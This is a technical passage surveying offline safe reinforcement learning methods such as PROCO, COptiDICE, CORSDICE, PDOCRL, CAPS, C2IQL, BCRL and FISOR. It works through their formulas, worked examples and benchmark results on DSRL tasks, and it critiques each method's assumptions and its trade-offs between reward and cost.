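Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max( h(s), V_h(s′) ),

where V_h(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. For simulated data, PROCO uses the worst next state that any of its networks predicts. A positive value means that the critic expects a violation.

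Suppose a car cannot avoid a crash t steps ahead. The formula gives its present state a value of 2γᵗ − 1, which is positive up to six steps before the crash with γ = 0.9 and up to 68 with γ = 0.99. To learn these values, PROCO has to simulate the car until it crashes, and prediction errors build up at each step. A cautious cost function flags states earlier, so shorter simulations are enough. In the navigation tasks, where the next state is hard to predict, longer simulations made the policies less safe.

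PROCO works with different offline methods. The table gives results for LSPC, CAPS (which switches between policies to suit the constraint) and FISOR (the feasibility-guided diffusion method of Zheng and colleagues). Costs are relative to the budget of 10, and each pair of numbers gives the result without PROCO, then with it.

| Method | Tasks within budget | Average normalised cost | Average normalised reward |
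|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 → 8 of 17 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 of 17 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 → 15 of 17 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

Xue and colleagues report large safety gains, and the table supports this, but the policies also earned much less reward. On five of the 15 tasks where FISOR with PROCO met the budget, its normalised reward was 0.03 or lower. Those policies may be safe mainly because they do very little of the task. When Xue and colleagues restored all the unsafe data, adding PROCO to FISOR still improved safety but lowered reward, so its advantage is clearest when violations are scarce.

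### If the written cost function is wrong

If the cost function misses a type of danger, the simulated violations omit it too, and the safety critic learns to treat it as safe. Checking known unsafe records helps only if they include that type. If that type accounts for 2% of all violations, a random sample of 100 unsafe records has a 13% chance of missing it. A miss is more likely if many of the records come from the same few incidents. The check is impossible if there are no unsafe records.

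A function that flags too much makes the policy needlessly cautious. PROCO's second check is meant to prevent this, but it requires choosing in advance what share of the safe data the function should flag. If the agents never came near danger, the right share may be close to zero, and a higher minimum would force the language model to label harmless states as unsafe.

Experiments confirm that the function's quality matters. Safety declined when Xue and colleagues removed either the instruction to be cautious or the checks. Of three language models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 produced less safe policies. When the function was good, the safety critic closely matched one trained on many real violations, and it almost never classified as safe a state that the other classified as unsafe.

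Xue and colleagues also prove that adding PROCO to a method does not lower the safety critic's estimate of danger at the logged states. The proof does not cover the policy's actual cost. On Walker2dVelocity, the normalised cost rose from 0.00 to 2.08 when they added PROCO to LSPC, and from 0.39 to 2.83 when they added it to CAPS.

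## Density-ratio methods and the missing behaviour policy

One way to avoid the problems of cloning is to use a method that needs no clone. Researchers often call such methods behaviour-agnostic, but the term can mean three things:

- **Not given:** the method works without being told the behaviour policy's action probabilities.
- **Not estimated:** the method does not estimate these probabilities from the data either.
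- **Independent of the collector:** the learned policy does not depend on which policy collected the data.

No offline method can be fully independent of the policy that collected its data. If a dataset has no record of overtaking in some state, it would look the same whether overtaking there had a cost of 0 or 1, so no method could determine that cost from the data.

The term appears in the title of a 2019 paper by Nachum and colleagues on DualDICE, which evaluates a policy the user already has. Finding a new policy is harder, because the method must also produce its own action probabilities. This matters for three constrained methods. The first is COptiDICE, by Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022). *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) proposed the second, CORSDICE, and a diffusion version, D-CORSDICE. The third is PDOCRL, by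 Ko and colleagues. The table compares these methods with WSAC, by Wei and colleagues, which measures a policy against a reference.

| Method | Needs to be given action probabilities | Estimates them |
|---|---|---|
| WSAC, in theory | yes | no |
| WSAC, as implemented | no | no |
| COptiDICE | no | implicitly, in its last step |
| CORSDICE | no | implicitly, in its last step |
| D-CORSDICE | no | yes, with a diffusion model |
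| PDOCRL | no | no |

### A linear programme over occupancy

Because expected reward and cost depend only on occupancy, one can search for the best occupancy d instead of the best policy:

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)
subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)κ,
Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′,
and d(s, a) ≥ 0.

The factor 1 − γ turns the budget on total discounted cost into a budget per step. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 becomes 0.1. The third line, the balance equation from the section on mixed data, ensures that some policy has the occupancy d. Each line is linear in the unknown values d(s, a), so this is a linear programme. A standard solver could handle a small one if the transition probabilities P were known.

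An offline learner does not know P, and it has records from the data distribution d_D rather than from d. Writing the occupancy as density ratio times data distribution, d(s, a) = w(s, a) d_D(s, a), solves the second problem:

Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) = Σ d_D(s, a) w(s, a) c(s, a) ≈ (1/N) Σ w(sᵢ, aᵢ) cᵢ.

The last expression averages over the N records, and the same step works for reward. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a costly action 10% of the time and the new policy takes it 55% of the time in the same state, so the ratio is 5.5. If one of ten records shows the action, with a cost of 1, the estimated cost is 5.5/10 = 0.55, which is correct.

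To remove P, the method gives each state a multiplier ν(s), which penalises violations of the balance equation there. It also gives the cost constraint the usual multiplier λ. Collecting all the terms that contain d(s, a) leaves

L = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀)] + E_D[ w(s, a) e(s, a) ] + λ(1 − γ)κ,
where e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

E_D averages over the records, and s₀ is a starting state. Each record contains the next state s′, so the learner can estimate every term without a model of P. It does not need β(a | s) either, because actions more likely under β already appear more often in the records. The multiplier ν depends only on the state, so the learner does not have to estimate the value of an unseen next action.

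### COptiDICE

*OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach for problems with reward alone, and COptiDICE later added the cost constraint. Both subtract a penalty α E_D[f(w)] from the reward, where f is a convex function that grows as w moves away from 1. The penalty keeps the occupancy close to that of the data, so it discourages changes in both the states the policy visits and the actions it takes.

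With the penalty, the best ratio for given multipliers has a simple formula. If f(w) = ½(w − 1)², for example, it is

w(s, a) = max( 0, 1 + e(s, a)/α ).

The quantity e measures how much better an action is than the state's baseline ν(s), after subtracting the weighted cost. With α = 1, an action with e = 0.5 gets a ratio of 1.5, and one with e = −1.2 gets 0. Substituting this formula into L leaves a single convex minimisation over ν and λ. COptiDICE adjusts λ by comparing the weighted average cost with the budget. Actor-critic methods have to train a policy, its critics and a multiplier together, each with a different objective.

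Lee and colleagues found that this simple version often violated the budget, because the ratio-weighted cost is only an estimate. Their remedy is to replace it with a deliberately high one. COptiDICE looks for new weights p̃ on the records that make the cost look as bad as possible without moving far from the data:

maximise Σ p̃ w(s, a) c(s, a)  subject to  D_KL(p̃ ‖ data) ≤ ε and the balance equation.

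The solution multiplies each record's weight by

exp{ [ w(s, a)( c(s, a) + γχ(s′) − χ(s) ) + (1 − γ)χ(s₀) ] / τ }

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Here τ is the multiplier for the limit on KL divergence, and χ(s) enforces the balance equation, as ν(s) did before. Records that lead to high cost count for more. Suppose 10% of the records have a weighted cost of 1 and the rest have 0. Ignoring the balance equation, ε = 0.01 raises the estimate from 0.10 to about 0.145. With ε = 0 it stays at 0.10.

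CoinDICE, an earlier method, proves that a similar calculation gives a valid upper confidence limit for large datasets when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N. That calculation also searches for the worst-case ratios. COptiDICE keeps its ratios fixed, which is faster, but the proof does not cover this. Reweighting also cannot add costs that are missing from the data, so the upper bound is zero when the dataset contains no violations.

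Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE on 10,000 random problems with few states and a cost limit of 0.1. One group of datasets came from behaviour policies with a cost of 0.09 and the other from policies with a cost of 0.11. Staying close to the data helped in the first group. In the second, it kept the competing methods, including a constrained version of SPIBB, over the limit, and only COptiDICE with the upper bound generally met the limit. The bound also lowered reward when data were scarce.

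In an experiment on a simulated walking robot, reward and cost rose for every method as the share of trajectories within the cost limit was reduced from 80% to 50% to 20%. The upper bound limited the violations, but the learned policy still depended on the behaviour policy that had collected the data.

### Semi-gradient versions estimate the wrong ratio

OptiDICE performed worse than other offline methods on large problems with continuous actions. Later work improved its scores by changing how ν is trained. The original gradient adjusts both ν(s) and ν(s′). The later versions use a semi-gradient, which treats ν(s′) as a fixed target and adjusts only ν(s), as many methods do when they train critics. They also replace the starting states in the objective with states from the whole dataset.

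Kim and colleagues show that the change alters the problem being solved. They study a simple version, SemiDICE, which fits a critic Q(s, a) to r + γν(s′) and then chooses ν to minimise

E_D[ ν(s) + α f*( (Q(s, a) − ν(s)) / α ) ],

where f* is a function derived from f whose slope is the density ratio w. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to ν(s) is zero, so at every state

Σₐ β(a | s) w(s, a) = 1.

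This makes w(s, a) β(a | s) a set of action probabilities. The learned w is therefore π(a | s)/β(a | s), a ratio of action probabilities, rather than a ratio of occupancies. The true density ratio has another factor:

w_π(s, a) = [ d_π(s)/d_D(s) ] × [ π(a | s)/β(a | s) ].

Without the first factor, the weighted average gives the cost of the new policy's actions in the states the old policies visited. Suppose the logged drivers spent 10% of their time close behind other cars, the new policy spends 30% there, and each step there costs 0.2 on average. SemiDICE would estimate a cost of 0.02 per step, but the true cost is 0.06. With a budget of 0.05, λ would fall even though the policy is over budget.

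The same error does little harm when only reward matters. SemiDICE approximately solves a problem with a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy at each state, much like the methods in the section on what the reference policy does, and its ratios still rank the actions within a state correctly for that problem. SemiDICE also gives at least one action at each state a positive ratio, whereas OptiDICE can assign zero to every action at a state, which leaves the policy untrained there.

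Kim and colleagues repair the cost estimate by calculating the missing factor, w(s) = d_π(s)/d_D(s). Given the action ratios w(a | s), the balance equation fixes it:

w(s′) d_D(s′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s) w(a | s) d_D(s, a).

They turn these equations into another convex minimisation over the records. An extra network estimates an average inside a convex function, because replacing that average with single records would bias the result. CORSDICE then alternates between running SemiDICE with reward r − λc and updating λ using the average of w(s) w(a | s) c(s, a).

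The table shows the error in estimating the return of SemiDICE policies on three D4RL locomotion tasks, measured as the root mean square error.

| Estimate | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE's own ratios | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| Repaired ratios | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |

These errors concern reward, but a method that incorrectly estimates how often a policy visits each state will also get the policy's cost wrong. In a separate test on small random problems, the repaired ratios satisfied the balance equation, but SemiDICE's did not.

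### Scores on DSRL

Kim and colleagues then ran CORSDICE on all 38 DSRL tasks. The table gives normalised reward / normalised cost, averaged over the tasks in each simulator. The last row counts tasks with an average normalised cost of at most 1.

| Simulator | Clone | Safe clone | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.47 / 2.36 | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.40 / 0.71 |
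| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.69 / 1.35 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.54 / 0.77 |
| MetaDrive | 0.56 / 1.41 | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 0.62 / 0.85 |
| Tasks within budget | 6 of 38 | 30 of 38 | 13 of 38 | 38 of 38 |

CORSDICE is far safer than COptiDICE, which exceeded the budget on most tasks despite its upper bound on cost. But ten of CORSDICE's 38 average costs lie between 0.9 and 1, so some of the five training runs behind each average may well have exceeded the budget. The gain over the safe clone is also uneven. On SwimmerVelocity, the safe clone earned a reward of 0.47 at a cost of 0.31, while CORSDICE earned 0.09 at a cost of 0.38.

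D-CORSDICE estimates the behaviour policy by cloning the data with a diffusion model, then uses the learned action ratios to steer the model's samples. It therefore carries all the risks of estimating that policy. In a comparison with a single tighter budget, D-CORSDICE and Zheng and colleagues' FISOR both met the constraint on all 26 tasks. D-CORSDICE earned more reward on average in Bullet Safety Gym (0.47 against 0.39) and MetaDrive (0.43 against 0.36), and about the same in Safety Gymnasium.

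### The behaviour policy returns when the agent has to act

To choose an action, the agent needs a probability, and a density ratio gives one only in combination with the behaviour policy:

π(a | s) = w(s, a) β(a | s) / Σ w(s, a′) β(a′ | s),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. COptiDICE and CORSDICE carry out this policy extraction by weighted cloning. They train a network to maximise

(1/N) Σ w(sᵢ, aᵢ) log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

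If action a appears n(s, a) times in the data at state s, the best action probabilities there are proportional to w(s, a) n(s, a). The counts replace β(a | s), so the method estimates the behaviour policy without fitting a separate model of it.

Consider again a state where the behaviour policy takes a harmless first action 90% of the time and a second action, which costs 1, 10% of the time. Their ratios are 0.5 and 5.5. The correct policy takes the second action with probability

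(0.1 × 5.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5) = 0.55.

This policy uses the whole one-step budget of 0.55. Suppose the learner has the right ratios but only ten records of the state.

| Records of the second action | Chance | Extracted probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 or more | 7% | at least 0.83 | at least 0.83 |

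In 26% of datasets, the extracted policy exceeds the budget by at least a third. In 35%, it never takes the second action and loses any reward from that action. The cost averaged over all datasets is only about 0.41, so reporting only the average would hide the violations.

Losing the rare action is more dangerous when that action is the safe one, as emergency braking is. Suppose instead that the common action costs 1, the rare action costs nothing, and the budget is 0.45. The correct policy again meets the budget exactly, but in 35% of datasets the extracted policy always takes the common action, so its cost is 1, more than twice the budget.

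More records reduce the error, but slowly. A count one standard deviation too high raises the extracted probability to 0.62 with 100 records (13 instead of 10) and to about 0.58 with 1,000.

Ratios fitted to the same ten records could correct some of these errors, though they could not restore an action missing from the records. If the second action appears twice, lowering its ratio to 2.75 and raising the other action's ratio to 0.5625 restores the second action's probability to 0.55. But a neural network shares its parameters across states, so its ratios may not adjust to the chance counts in each state.

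### When more data do not help

Ko and colleagues prove that weighted cloning can fail even with a very large dataset. Their Proposition 1 uses a one-step problem with two equally likely states, x and y, and two actions. On average, the data contain all four state-action pairs equally often. Only two policies are available, and the learned ratio depends on the number of records N.

| | x, action 0 | x, action 1 | y, action 0 | y, action 1 |
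|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Good policy | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad policy | 7/8 | 1/8 | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Learned ratio | 2 − 1/N | 1/N | 0 | 2 |

Actions at x give no reward, so only the choice at y matters. The good policy has an expected reward of 1/2 and the bad one 1/14. If the data distribution is known, multiplying it by the ratios and normalising at each state gives an optimal policy, which always takes action 1 at y. Weighted cloning with exact averages over the data distribution also selects the good policy, but the good policy beats the bad one by only log 7/(2N) in the cloning objective.

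With a real dataset, the two policies' scores differ by

(log 7 / N) × [ 2(n_y1 − n_x0) + (n_x0 + n_x1)/N ],

where n_x0 is the number of records with state x and action 0, and so on. The last term is at most 1. If action 0 at x appears even once more than action 1 at y, weighted cloning selects the bad policy. Ko and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1/4 for every dataset size. The exact probability is about 41% with ten records and 47% with 100, and it approaches 50% as N grows. Sampling noise in the scores shrinks as 1/√N, while the good policy's advantage shrinks as 1/N.

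The problem has no cost constraint, but the bad policy can also do worse on cost. If action 0 at y has a cost of 1, the good policy's expected cost is 0 and the bad policy's is 3/7.

This example depends on an unusual combination of conditions, in which the learned ratio approaches the reverse of the good policy's preferences at x as the dataset grows, and the policy class links behaviour at x to behaviour at y. Extracting a separate policy at each state would succeed once the dataset contained a record of action 1 at y, because the ratio for action 0 there is zero. The proposition therefore rules out a general guarantee for weighted cloning with a restricted set of policies. It does not show how often the failure occurs in practice, although neural networks do link behaviour across states.

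### Making the policy a variable

PDOCRL avoids extraction by choosing the policy directly. In the original linear programme, the occupancy d has to serve both as a weight on the data and as the source of the policy. Ko and colleagues make a copy d̃ for the policy and require d̃ = d. A multiplier Q(s, a) enforces the match, a technique known as Lagrangian decomposition. They then write the copy as

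d̃(s, a) = π(a | s) [ (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s̄, ā) d(s̄, ā) ],

where the sum runs over previous states s̄ and actions ā. The bracket gives the share of time spent arriving at s, and π decides what to do there. The copy now satisfies the balance equation for any π, and the policy it defines is π itself.

Replacing d with w times the data distribution gives an objective that the learner can estimate from records. In cost notation, with a single starting state s₀, it is

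L(w, π; Q, λ) = (1 − γ) Q(s₀, π) + (1/N) Σ w(sᵢ, aᵢ)[ rᵢ − λcᵢ + γQ(s′ᵢ, π) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ] + λ(1 − γ)κ,

where Q(s, π) averages Q over the actions of π. The learner chooses w and π to maximise L, and Q and λ to minimise it. Neither β nor its counts appear in any final conversion from ratios to actions.

The next-state term depends on actions that π might take but that are missing from the data. These actions never appear in the subtracted term Q(sᵢ, aᵢ), so the minimisation can lower their values as far as the critic class allows. The lower values make the policy avoid these actions.

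With exact averages, the solution (ŵ, π̂; Q̂, λ̂) gives an optimal policy for the following reasons. Here J_r and J_c are again discounted totals, and π* is the best policy within budget.

1. If w is the true density ratio of π, the terms with Q cancel, and L equals (1 − γ)[ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ) ] for every Q.
2. If Q is the true critic of π for the reward r − λc, the inconsistency in the brackets averages to zero. L then has the same value for every w.
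3. At the solution, no change in w or π can raise L and no change in Q or λ can lower it. So L(w*, π*; Q̂, λ̂) ≤ L(ŵ, π̂; Q, λ) for every permitted Q and λ, where w* is the ratio of π*.
4. The left side is at least (1 − γ)J_r(π*), because π* is within budget. Setting λ = 0 and using the true critic of π̂ makes the right side (1 − γ)J_r(π̂). So π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*.
5. Suppose π̂ exceeds the per-step budget by m. Setting λ = 1 + 1/φ shows that its extra reward per step must be at least (1 + 1/φ)m. If some policy meets the budget with a margin φ, however, exceeding it by m can add at most m/φ. Both can be true only if m = 0.

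### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires coverage of an optimal policy, a known upper limit C* on that policy's density ratio, the margin φ, and a class of ratios that includes the correct one. It also requires the records to be independent draws from one distribution, a condition that successive steps of a trajectory do not meet.

The strongest assumption is that the critic class contains every candidate policy's true critics, both for reward and for reward combined with the penalised constraint. Ko and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when this assumption fails. From the start, going left leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Going right leads to a junction, where left leads to a state that gives a reward of 2 at every step and right leads to a state that gives no reward. With γ = 0.5, the highest discounted return is 1 whether the agent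 first goes left or right.

If the class contains only optimal critics, going right at the start has the same value as going left, because that value is calculated for an agent that then turns left at the junction. A policy that turns right twice can therefore pass as a solution, although it earns nothing. The density ratio in the example covers only the route that starts left, so the objective doesn't depend on what the policy does at the junction. Including the policy's own critic in the class would expose the failure, because that critic gives going right at the start a value of zero.

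When all the assumptions hold, the final policy's reward per step is below the optimum, and its cost per step above the budget, by at most an error of order

C* ( 1/φ + 1/(1 − γ) ) √( log( |W||Π||Q| / δ ) / N )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |W|, |Π| and |Q| are the numbers of candidate ratios, policies and critics. Halving the error takes four times as many records. Suppose C* = 5, φ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and the logarithm is 20. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 per step, or 10 units of cost over 1,000 steps, requires about 60 billion records.

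PDOCRL also returns one of its intermediate policies at random, and the bound applies to the average over this draw, so an individual policy can exceed the budget by more than the bound. Lowering the budget in advance would offset the average error, but not the variation between policies.

### How PDOCRL performs

Ko and colleagues have released code and tested PDOCRL on the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks in DSRL, with the benchmark's usual budgets and training runs. They also tested a version that learns only ratios and then extracts a policy. The table gives normalised reward / normalised cost.

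| Task | PDOCRL | Version with extraction |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.48 / 0.86 | −1.06 / 2.69 |
| CarRun | 0.80 / 0.11 | −0.59 / 4.63 |
| DroneRun | 0.10 / 0.84 | −0.26 / 0.35 |
| AntRun | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.21 / 0.01 |
| BallCircle | 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 2.19 |
| CarCircle | 0.63 / 0.11 | −0.04 / 3.87 |
| DroneCircle | −0.26 / 0.26 | −0.11 / 1.30 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.65 |
| Average | 0.30 / 0.30 | −0.22 / 1.96 |

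PDOCRL stayed within budget on every task, which none of the paper's seven baselines did. But it had the lowest average reward of the eight methods, and its reward was 0.10 or less on four tasks, so some of its safety may come from doing very little.

Ko and colleagues take the comparison between the two versions of PDOCRL as evidence that extraction is a bottleneck, but extraction cannot fully explain the difference. COptiDICE also extracts its policy from ratios, and its average reward in the same paper is 0.55, compared with −0.22 for the PDOCRL version with extraction, although its average cost is worse at 2.55. The two PDOCRL versions also optimise different objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of extraction.

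The implementation does not satisfy the theorem's assumption of exact minimisation over the critic class in every round, because gradient training of neural networks does not provide it. The assumption about critics is also impossible to check on these tasks, and Ko and colleagues leave weakening it to future work. Their tests omit the other 30 DSRL tasks and do not compare PDOCRL with CORSDICE. They also use only the standard datasets, so they do not show what happens when most of the logged trajectories are unsafe, the condition under which COptiDICE's costs rose.

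## Learning values from logged actions only

Like COptiDICE and CORSDICE, implicit Q-learning (IQL) never estimates the value of an unseen next action, but it uses ordinary critics. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced it for problems without costs in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), and several recent safe methods build on it. These methods train their critics without a clone of the behaviour policy, but they depend on the behaviour policy when they derive a policy from those critics.

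### Implicit Q-learning

IQL replaces the value of the next action a′ with a learned state value V(s′), and minimises two losses over the records:

critic loss = E_D[ ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )² ],
value loss = E_D[ |τ − 1{u < 0}| u² ],  where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The term 1{u < 0} equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. The second formula is the expectile loss. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average of Q over the logged actions. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when Q is above V as when Q is below V, so V moves towards the value of the best logged action. Both losses use only logged actions. The critic loss averages over next states, so one lucky outcome does not make an action look good.

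The value still depends on how often each action appears. Suppose that at some state overtaking is worth 1 and braking 0.

| τ | V if 30% of records show overtaking | V if 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The best logged action has a value of 1 in both columns, but IQL's estimate of the state's value is far too low when that action is rare. Raising τ reduces this error but makes V more sensitive to a few overestimated values.

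### Reward and cost under the same policy

At its minimum, the expectile loss makes V a weighted average of Q. The weights define an implied policy:

π_τ(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × (τ if Q(s, a) ≥ V(s), otherwise 1 − τ).

In the first column of the table, with τ = 0.9, this policy overtakes 79% of the time, which is why V is 0.79.

A constrained method also needs a cost value. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* suggests learning it in a similar way, and setting τ below 0.5 moves the estimate towards the logged action with the lowest cost. Suppose overtaking also has a cost of 1 and braking has none. Setting τ = 0.1 for cost gives a cost value of 0.05, because the implied policy overtakes 5% of the time. Together, the two estimates describe a policy with a reward of 0.79 and a cost of 0.05. No such policy exists, since every mixture of these two actions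 has equal reward and cost. Applying the weights from the reward estimate to the costs gives the correct cost value, 0.79.

*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) addresses this mismatch. It first introduces constrained implicit Q-learning, which estimates cost values under the same implied policy as the reward values. C2IQL adds a model that converts discounted costs into undiscounted ones, because budgets usually limit the undiscounted total. No fixed formula can do this conversion, because different totals can have the same discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, a discounted cost of about 5 can mean five collisions at the start of a run or a hundred costly steps between steps 250 and 350. C2IQL also takes the budget as an input, so one trained policy can serve several budgets. On DSRL, Liu, Li and Zhang report higher rewards than the baselines while meeting the constraint under different budgets.

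### CAPS: switching between policies

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) presents CAPS, which keeps reward and cost separate during training and combines them when the agent acts.

1. Train a reward critic on rewards alone and a cost critic on costs alone, for example with IQL.
2. Extract one policy that maximises reward and one that minimises cost. Further policies with intermediate trade-offs are optional.
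3. At each state, let every policy propose an action. Discard an action if its predicted cost plus the cost so far exceeds the budget.
4. Take the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, take the proposal with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. The reward policy's action is to overtake, with a predicted future cost of 5, and the cost policy's action is to brake, with a predicted future cost of 1. Only braking keeps the predicted total within the budget. If the cost so far were 4, both actions would, and CAPS would choose the one with the higher predicted reward.

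The cost critic's estimates assume that the agent follows the cost-minimising policy after the current action, which is reasonable because CAPS can switch to that policy at any time. The reward critic's estimates assume that the agent keeps maximising reward, which the filter may later prevent, so they tend to be too high. Chemingui and colleagues call this way of choosing actions a heuristic. They also tried evaluating each policy's reward and cost separately, which seems more consistent. However, the new cost estimates often put actions over the limit, so the agent became too cautious and earned much less reward.

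The safety theorem assumes a perfect cost critic and a fallback policy with the lowest possible cost. The implementation weakens the second assumption because both policies share most of a neural network. In the CarGoal1 task with IQL, sharing raised the cost policy's cost from about 10 to about 15, but also raised reward.

Random outcomes can also push the expected cost over budget. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 left and considers an action that leads to an unavoidable cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and to no cost otherwise. The expected cost is 1, so the action is allowed. If no cost occurs, the agent still has a budget of 1 and may take the same action again. With up to 20 such choices, its expected cost is about 8.8. The theorem includes a term (T − t)ε for this excess, where T − t is the number of steps left and ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable cost between the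 possible next states. The term is zero if outcomes are deterministic. Over 1,000 steps, even ε = 0.02 allows 20 units of extra cost.

### Budget-conditioned reachability

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, change how the agent updates its budget after a chance event. Let Q*_c(s, a) be the lowest expected future cost after taking action a, and V*_c(s) the lowest from state s. The agent carries a budget b and may take only actions with Q*_c(s, a) ≤ b. After each step, the budget becomes

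b′ = V*_c(s′) + ( b − Q*_c(s, a) ) / γ.

In the gamble above, without discounting, b and Q*_c are both 1, so the new budget equals the lowest cost from the next state. This budget is 10 after an unlucky outcome and 0 after a lucky one, so a lucky agent can't gamble again.

The safety guarantee follows from one line of algebra. Because Q*_c(s, a) = c + γE[V*_c(s′)],

c + γE[b′] = c + γE[V*_c(s′)] + b − Q*_c(s, a) = b.

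The present cost plus the expected discounted future budget always equals the current budget b. The budget at the next state s′ never falls below V*_c(s′), the lowest expected cost achievable from there, so some action always keeps expected cost within budget. By induction, expected future cost never exceeds b. The method gives more budget to starting states with higher lowest costs. If two starting states are equally likely, with lowest costs of 0 and 8, an overall budget of 10 becomes 6 for the first and 14 for the second. The guarantee requires exact cost values and a budget that at least one policy can meet. The method can also exclude some policies that would have stayed within budget.

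Training has three steps.

1. Learn Q*_c and V*_c from the records with IQL, ignoring reward and setting τ to 0.5 or less.
2. For each record, draw a budget b at random between Q*_c(s, a) and the largest possible cost, and calculate b′. The state becomes (s, b).
3. Run IQL for reward on these extended records and extract a policy that takes b as an input.

Every record can therefore contribute, but only at budgets large enough for its action. The third step does not forbid actions that exceed the budget, so avoiding them depends on staying close to the behaviour policy. Brahmanage and Kumar rely on the observation that offline learning "naturally stays close to the behavior policy", and found that they needed no extra penalty.

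Random budgets also change the mix of actions that the policy learns from. Suppose the largest possible cost is 100. A record with a predicted cost of 60 gets a budget drawn uniformly from 60 to 100, while one with a predicted cost of 0 gets a budget drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. At a budget of 80, the ratio of costly to zero-cost actions is therefore 2.5 times the ratio in the original data.

In a small grid world with a known solution, the method (BCRL) met the budget and earned slightly less reward than the best policy when movements were noisy. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained it on about two years of ship tracks from the Singapore Strait. In simulated replays of congested traffic, the original captains came within 555 metres of another vessel in 30% of cases, compared with 26% for BCRL. CAPS had fewer close encounters (23%) but reached its destination only 73% of the time, compared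 with 88% for BCRL. BCRL's improvement of four percentage points over the captains is close to the variation between training runs (three points), and the other ships followed their recorded paths without reacting.

### The behaviour policy inside the result

IQL, BCRL and the IQL version of CAPS all extract a policy by advantage-weighted cloning. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the state's baseline. The policy network maximises

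E_D[ exp( A(s, a)/α ) log π(a | s) ],

and a sufficiently flexible network converges to

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) exp( A(s, a)/α ).

This policy solves the KL-penalised problem from the section on what the reference policy does, because V(s) is the same for every action and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. As in the last step of COptiDICE, β(a | s) comes from the action frequencies in the logged data.

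Suppose a safe action makes up 2% of the records at a state and the alternative has an advantage of zero. The safe action's share in the learned policy is then as follows.

| A/α of the safe action | Weight | Share in the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 3.9 | 49 | 50% |
| 6.1 | 441 | 90% |

If the alternative costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, only the last row is safe. That result would be hard to reach in many implementations, because weights of several hundred let a few records dominate training. Capping the weights at 100 limits the safe action's share to at most 67%.

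Extraction can also undo the consistency between reward and cost. In the earlier example, the implied policy overtakes 79% of the time, so its estimated cost is 0.79. The extracted policy overtakes 54% of the time with α = 1 and 96% with α = 0.25. Unless the method evaluates cost again after extraction, its cost estimate is wrong for the policy that runs.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for extracting a policy from learned values on eight tasks without costs. Weighted cloning often made poor use of the values. On one walking task with 10 million records and IQL critics, it scored 191, while choosing the highest-valued action among samples from a clone scored 368 and directly maximising the critic with a cloning term scored 425. The differences were small on some other tasks. Both alternatives also rely on the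 behaviour policy. Direct maximisation can move the policy to actions between the logged ones, where a cost critic may be wrong.

Park and colleagues also found that performance often depended on how well the policy network generalised to states absent from the data. Training critics only on logged actions doesn't help with this, because the network must still select actions in those states.

### FISOR: a hard cut and a soft weight

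FISOR, the feasibility-guided diffusion method of Zheng and colleagues, aims for no violations at any step. Its hazard critic Q_h(s, a), like PROCO's safety critic, is positive when a violation seems unavoidable, and V_h(s) is the lowest hazard available at the state. Finding that minimum over logged actions would normally require a model of the behaviour policy. FISOR reverses the expectile loss instead, so that low hazards count more. It then trains a diffusion model to produce

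π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) w(s, a).

The weight depends on whether the state seems feasible:

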